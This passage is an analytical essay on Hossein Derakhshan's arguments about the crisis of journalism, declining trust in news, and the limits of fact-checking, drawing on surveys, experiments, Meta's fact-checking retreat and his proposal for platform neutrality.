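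That second definition comes from Derakhshan's *AI can't conjure up an Errol Morris* (Nieman Lab, 2019), in which he predicted that AI would kill most of the remaining newsroom jobs but could never replace people who construct long emotional narratives. He argued that emotion lies outside the domain of reason, while machine learning works by mathematics. The argument was weak from the start, since a digital recording of a song is also only numbers and can still move people. As a claim about writing, it is now untenable. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) found that readers could not reliably tell poems by an early version of ChatGPT from poems by famous poets, and rated the machine's more favourably. Machines can also hold people's attention in conversation. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, Fang describes an Orthodox priest who spent most of a flight to Boston talking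 to the chatbot Grok, and wonders whether it was meeting an emotional need. Derakhshan's examples still have some force because Morris and the reporter Bob Woodward depend on getting people to tell them things, which takes more than a gift for moving prose.

### What he says about trust

The part of the argument about lost trust has the least support in Derakhshan's own writing. In December 2018 he wrote that the core crisis of journalism "is not about business models, quality, ethics, or trust", and the description of his 2019 re:publica talk, *Goodbye News, Hello Drama*, repeats the sentence. He knew that many people distrusted journalists, and he mentions in the Medium essay that the public considers them too soft on power and too close to the wealthy. But he treats this as one of the industry's many troubles and doesn't base any argument on it.

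He takes trust more seriously in "Mass personalization of truth". He uses "truth" in an unusual sense, to mean people's shared, felt sense of how things are or should be. When automated systems give each person a separate version of it, he writes, "our shared trust in social institutions such as science, education, or law erodes." Here the loss of trust is a consequence of technology, and it concerns institutions in general more than the news. He offers no measurements. His 2021 chapter appears in *Media, Technology and Education in a Post-Truth Society*, edited by Grech (2021). The book's subtitle includes the phrase "the Death of Trust", but the phrase describes the whole collection and should not be attributed to him. In the chapter's abstract, Derakhshan still calls the crisis of journalism "primarily a crisis of the news as a cultural form".

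The 2017 report also raises the opposite concern, that people trust some sources too much. Wardle and Derakhshan argue that disinformation travels quickly because it passes between friends and relatives, whom people tend to believe. Grech quotes the writer Moisés Naím as saying that confidence in governments, journalists and scientists has fallen, yet people trust anonymous messages on Facebook and WhatsApp. If this is right, people trust institutions less but have shifted some of that trust to other sources.

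Trust in the media has fallen steeply in the United States over several decades. Thomas reports in *Trust and trustworthiness* that the polling company Gallup found 72% of Americans trusted the media a great deal or a fair amount in 1976, compared with 32% about four decades later. Gallup's figure for 2025 was 28%. The share had already fallen to about half by 2005, when Facebook was still a site for students, so social media cannot have started the decline.

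The change is less dramatic elsewhere. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 44% of people said in 2018 that they trusted most news most of the time, and 40% said so in 2025, the third year in a row at that level. Interest fell much further, from 63% of people being very or extremely interested in news in 2017 to 48% in 2023. The share who sometimes or often avoid news rose from 29% in 2017 to 40% in 2025. Nielsen (2024), in *2024 Digital News Report out*, describes a "continually fraying connection" between much of the public and much of the news industry. The set of countries in the survey has changed, so small differences mean little, but interest seems to have fallen faster than trust, which gives Derakhshan some support.

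But the two losses overlap. In the institute's 2022 survey, 29% of those who avoided the news said they did so because it was untrustworthy or biased. It is also unclear what people mean when they tell a pollster that they distrust the media. The National (2026) treats the Reuters Institute's latest survey as confirmation of a warning that the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave in her BBC Reith Lectures about two decades ago. But O'Neill pointed out that people keep relying on institutions they say they distrust, and she thought the evidence showed a culture of suspicion more clearly than a crisis of trust.

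## Where fact-checking helps, and what he proposes besides it

In 2019, two years after he called fact-checking indispensable, Derakhshan published "Disinfo Wars", a short essay that suggests where fact-checking works best. He presented it as an expansion of the model in the Council of Europe report, which had separated the people who make a message from those who receive it. He divided both the agents and their targets into states, non-state organisations (such as newspapers, charities and lobby groups) and the public. This gives nine kinds of campaign, and the table paraphrases his examples.

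| Agent | Targeting a state | Targeting an organisation | Targeting the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The US and Britain give Poland and Denmark false information about Iraq's weapons | The same governments leak false claims to the *New York Times* and the BBC | An authoritarian state misleads people through its own television |
| Organisation | Groups for or against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, send Western governments false reports of chemical attacks | Competitors feed each other falsehoods | The American gun lobby spreads false information about shootings |
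| Public | Someone reports a bomb that doesn't exist | Someone sends a newsroom a false witness report | Someone spreads rumours or private chats to hurt another person |

Derakhshan argues that campaigns against organisations are the most likely to succeed and also the cheapest to counter, because organisations are relatively small and, in his view, "primarily rational structures". States are hard to deceive because they have administrative rules and ways to verify what they hear. The public is easy to deceive but "very hard (and expensive) to protect", because it is large and responds emotionally, and because nobody knows how, or how much, bad information affects people's minds. He therefore wants funders to concentrate on helping organisations resist these campaigns.

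This is his clearest later statement about fact-checking, and it limits the practice without rejecting it. It also changes what the practice involves, since Facebook's fact-checkers publish verdicts on claims already circulating, whereas a newsroom that recognizes a false leak doesn't run the story. Derakhshan doesn't specify how the money should be spent, but training and extra staff to verify documents and images would fit his argument, as would the "strategic silence" that he and Wardle recommended in 2017.

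### The Iraq example

His main example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In his account, American and British officials duped professional news organisations, which then sold the war to the public. A *New York Times* story from September 2002 may be an example. Citing unnamed officials, the paper reported on its front page that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice-President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same day, so a claim from inside the administration reached the public with the authority of an independent newspaper. In 2004 the paper's editors admitted that some of their coverage before the war had lacked rigour.

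The episode shows why a government would want to deceive a newspaper, but it is weak support for Derakhshan's conclusion about where to spend money. He chose a case in which the deception worked, and he doesn't compare it with leaks that failed or with propaganda aimed directly at the public. George W. Bush and Tony Blair also made the case for war in speeches, so it is hard to know how much the newspapers added. The *New York Times* failed badly even though it had experienced editors and specialist reporters, so newsrooms may be harder to protect than he suggests. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a rival newspaper company, published intelligence officials' doubts, but the war still went ahead.

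His first example is also hard to reconcile with his view that states are difficult targets, because in it two governments receive false information from their allies. The report defines disinformation by intent, so if officials believed what they said about the weapons, they were spreading misinformation, not disinformation. In his slides for the essay, Derakhshan labels the leak to the *New York Times* "Conspiracy", assuming that the officials knew their claims were false.

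Protecting newsrooms may still be worthwhile, because one editor's decision can keep a falsehood from millions of readers. But this protection matters less when politicians can reach those readers without a newspaper, as Derakhshan had noticed by 2018.

### Effects on beliefs, votes and sharing

Researchers know more about the effects of corrections than "Disinfo Wars" might suggest. Several meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, have found that fact-checking has a positive effect overall, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people discuss doubtful news. It adds that most of this research concerns the short-term effect of a single fact-check, so there is less evidence about whether the benefit lasts.

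Correcting voters' beliefs doesn't necessarily change how they vote. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera, Sergei Guriev, Emeric Henry and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya ran an experiment with 2,480 voters. Les Surligneurs' *Le « fact-checking » est-il efficace ?* (2022) describes how a control group read nothing, a second group read misleading claims about refugees by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, and another read the claims and a fact-check. The claims were persuasive. People who saw the fact-check learned the correct figures but supported Le Pen as much as those who had read only her claims. The researchers suspected that the corrections had kept immigration on voters' minds. This is good evidence for Derakhshan's view that facts alone don't settle political loyalties, and it resembles the 2017 report's account of Trump's supporters.

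Fact-checks are much better at reducing sharing. In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (2022), Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign. Some participants also had to see a fact-check, and others could choose whether to view one. Sharing of the false statements fell by about 45% in both groups. Each extra click required to share also reduced sharing substantially, which suggests that many people didn't care much about passing the statements on.

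The best evidence from ordinary use of Facebook comes from an 18-month study by Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025), *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*. They worked with the French news agency AFP, the world's largest fact-checking organisation and one of Facebook's partners. According to a January 2026 report in Indicator, a publication about digital deception, one of the researchers joined AFP's fact-checking unit in December 2021 and collected data on 944 hoax stories. AFP's journalists proposed stories at daily meetings, checked some and left others because they ran out of time or could not find definitive evidence. The researchers compared how the circulation of checked and unchecked stories changed over time, so that they would not mistake a general decline in interest for an effect of fact-checking.

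Fact-checking reduced circulation by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories that AFP rated "False". This is well below the 45% in the earlier experiment, probably because participants there saw the correction before they decided whether to share, while a story on Facebook may already have been spreading for days. The comparison between stories AFP refuted and stories it could not refute is also imperfect, because the two groups may differ in other ways and may spread differently.

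The result for milder ratings supports Derakhshan's critique. If fact-checks have no measurable effect on stories rated less severely than "False", they can do little about the true but fragmented and superficial information that worried Postman.

Users' behavior after a fact-check is harder for him to explain. A fact-check more than doubled the rate at which people deleted their posts, and users whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories were less likely to share misinformation later. In 2017 he and Wardle had objected that flagging posts assumes readers are rational. Many of these users did respond, although perhaps not because they cared about the truth. Some may have deleted their posts out of embarrassment, or to protect their reach, since Facebook showed posts rated "False" to fewer people.

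Research on X is less encouraging about the people who post falsehoods. X relies on Community Notes, in which users write corrections and an algorithm chooses which ones to publish. In the company's own test, notes reduced people's decisions to like and repost misinformation by 25% to 34%, according to *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025). But *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that users generally keep their followers after their posts are corrected. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that they do not detectably post less misleading material afterwards either. As Derakhshan's account of belonging would predict, a note can slow the spread of one post without weakening the bond between a writer and an audience.

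### Meta's retreat from fact-checking

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. He said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they have created." An article in Indicator points out that he gave no evidence. Its author helped start the programme in 2016 and so is not neutral, but the evidence from France shows that it did some good. Zuckerberg was right that many Americans distrust fact-checkers. In a 2019 Pew survey cited in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?*, 70% of Republicans thought they were biased, but that doesn't show that fact-checkers made people lose trust in anything else.

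He also associated fact-checkers with censorship. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, examined 2,053 debunking articles by 16 of Meta's partners in Europe and Latin America. Most of the false content stayed online, with or without a label. About 30% disappeared, though it is unclear whether Facebook or the people who posted it removed it. The fact-checkers interviewed for the study preferred answering false claims to deleting them.

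Meta's fact-checking programme still operates outside the United States. According to Indicator, Meta has renewed many of its contracts with fact-checkers there to the end of 2026, often for much less money. It plans to introduce its own version of Community Notes worldwide and has since announced an expansion to sixteen Latin American countries. Meta says the American pilot produces twice as many notes a day as there used to be fact-checks, but the notes mostly correct other things. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X.

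*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) concludes that volunteers need professional fact-checking to write good notes, and Meta's decision threatens the organisations that provide it. In an industry survey reported in *Community Notes* (2025), 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to reduce their output because of the decision, 29% expected to cut jobs and 8% thought they might close.

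Even before the cuts, Meta's programme prohibited partners from checking political speech, as Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) note in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*. This rule would probably have exempted a minister's false claim about another country's weapons, the kind of falsehood Derakhshan uses as his main example.

### Is misinformation the wrong target?

In "Misinformation on Misinformation" (2023), Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi argue that misinformation causes more alarm than the evidence justifies. They point out that sharing or clicking on a story doesn't prove that someone believes it, that people are more often uninformed than misinformed, and that false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them. They also warn against blaming misinformation for complex social and economic problems.

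Derakhshan agrees with much of this. He also treats false stories as a symptom, and he had said in 2019 that media do not infect society like a virus. But if researchers have overestimated the power of false stories because they mistook attention for influence, he may have made the same mistake about video and the stream. Altay and his colleagues also consider it an error to treat misinformation as mainly a problem of social media, and Derakhshan made social media central to his own account. Researchers still disagree, and Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than the sceptics think.

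Fact-checkers also make a more practical argument, that particular falsehoods hurt particular people whatever their ultimate causes. In its comment to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, AFP (2025) described rumours that stoke ethnic tension in Myanmar and deepfake videos that swindle people in Indonesia and Malaysia out of their savings. In the Philippines, protesters were harassed after online posts falsely claimed they were actors. AFP earns money from Meta's programme, but these harms don't depend on any theory about elections. A warning that reaches someone before they send money to a swindler is useful even if it doesn't increase their trust in institutions.

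Few fact-checkers claim that their work is enough. Carlos Hernández-Echevarría of the Spanish organisation Maldita.es told Zylbeari (2024), in *The future of truth*, that people do change their minds but that fact-checking alone cannot solve the problem. His organisation has been trying other methods. After the 2024 floods in Valencia, a rumour spread that the authorities were hiding deaths in an underground car park. Maldita.es asked how the rumour could be true, so that readers could test its premises themselves, rather than only declaring it false. Stremlau and colleagues call this "argument-checking". It treats readers as more capable of reasoning than Derakhshan usually does.

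### A society of one

Derakhshan's own remedies concern the platforms more than the stories on them. In 2019 he proposed a European social platform for news. According to Open Future's *What is a “European Alternative” to X?*, 54 members of the European Parliament have since called for alternatives to the dominant platforms, after people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to create sexual images of others without their consent. But a European platform that sold advertising would have the same reasons as the current ones to discourage links and keep people scrolling. Public funding could remove that pressure, but people who have lost interest in news might not use the platform.

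By the end of 2020, Derakhshan was more worried about personalisation. In *On the mass personalisation of truth* (2021), he explains the danger through a memory of solitary confinement. Guards and interrogators had told him that nobody on his ward received books or newspapers. One afternoon he heard the rustle of a newspaper through the ventilation shafts and realised that other prisoners had something he hadn't known he was missing.

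He thinks automated systems could put everyone in this position. A company can use predictions about each customer to decide whether they get a loan or how much they pay for health insurance. To recognise discrimination, people need to know how the company treats others, and a fully personalised service hides this. He calls the extreme case a "society of one". In politics, a candidate could campaign as a racist to one group of voters and as an anti-racist to another.

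Fact-checking would help little against such a candidate, because both messages could consist of promises and opinions, with no false statements. Making the messages public would help more. The 2017 report had already asked governments to require disclosure of whom political advertisements target, and that recommendation suits this problem better than most of his later proposals.

His evidence is mainly commercial. He writes, for example, that nearly 60% of Amazon's sales conversions come from personalised recommendations, which shows that personalisation sells goods but not that it makes people lose trust in science or the law. His prison story is also more hopeful than his conclusion, since he learned the truth by chance through a system designed to isolate him. People outside prison can compare their prices and feeds much more easily.

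AI makes the concern more plausible, and Derakhshan's current research deals with it. Stremlau and colleagues observe that people increasingly use AI systems to verify claims. An answer in a private chat is harder for others to correct than a public post. But in a short blog post, Derakhshan is fairly relaxed about AI in general. He describes the models as "almost humans", morally ambivalent and in need of education and law enforcement, and expects some of them to lie whatever anyone does. In comparing them to humans, he overlooks his own point about personalisation, because a human liar cannot hold millions of separate conversations at once.

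### Platform neutrality

His most detailed remedy is platform neutrality, which he set out in an undated paper on his blog. Derakhshan wants the law to separate a platform's core code, its algorithms or AI models, and its users' data. Users could then run another company's algorithm on Facebook or Google Maps. He compares this to the 1990s, when the separation of hardware, operating systems and software transformed personal computing. One company might sell a news feed that explains what it prioritises and lets parents adjust what their children see, while another might sell a map plugin that suggests safer routes at night. He describes this as using market dynamics against themselves "for the public good".

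The proposal develops a suggestion in the 2017 report that platforms let users adjust their own feeds. It also addresses one of the causes he names, a few companies' control over what people see. Under platform neutrality, a reader who misses blogs could choose an algorithm that favours long texts and links, and Facebook couldn't stop them.

He expects competition to resolve concerns about monopoly, transparency, accountability and privacy. The claim about privacy is the least convincing, because an outside algorithm needs personal data to work, and every additional company that handles the data could misuse it. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an outside app collected the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

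Platform neutrality could also make the "society of one" more likely. If everyone chooses a different algorithm, people may have even less in common than they do on a feed that one company controls. Users would gain the autonomy Derakhshan values, but they would not regain the shared public space whose loss he fears. A market in algorithms also would not change why people follow the news, and those who want to see their own side win could choose a feed that shows it winning.
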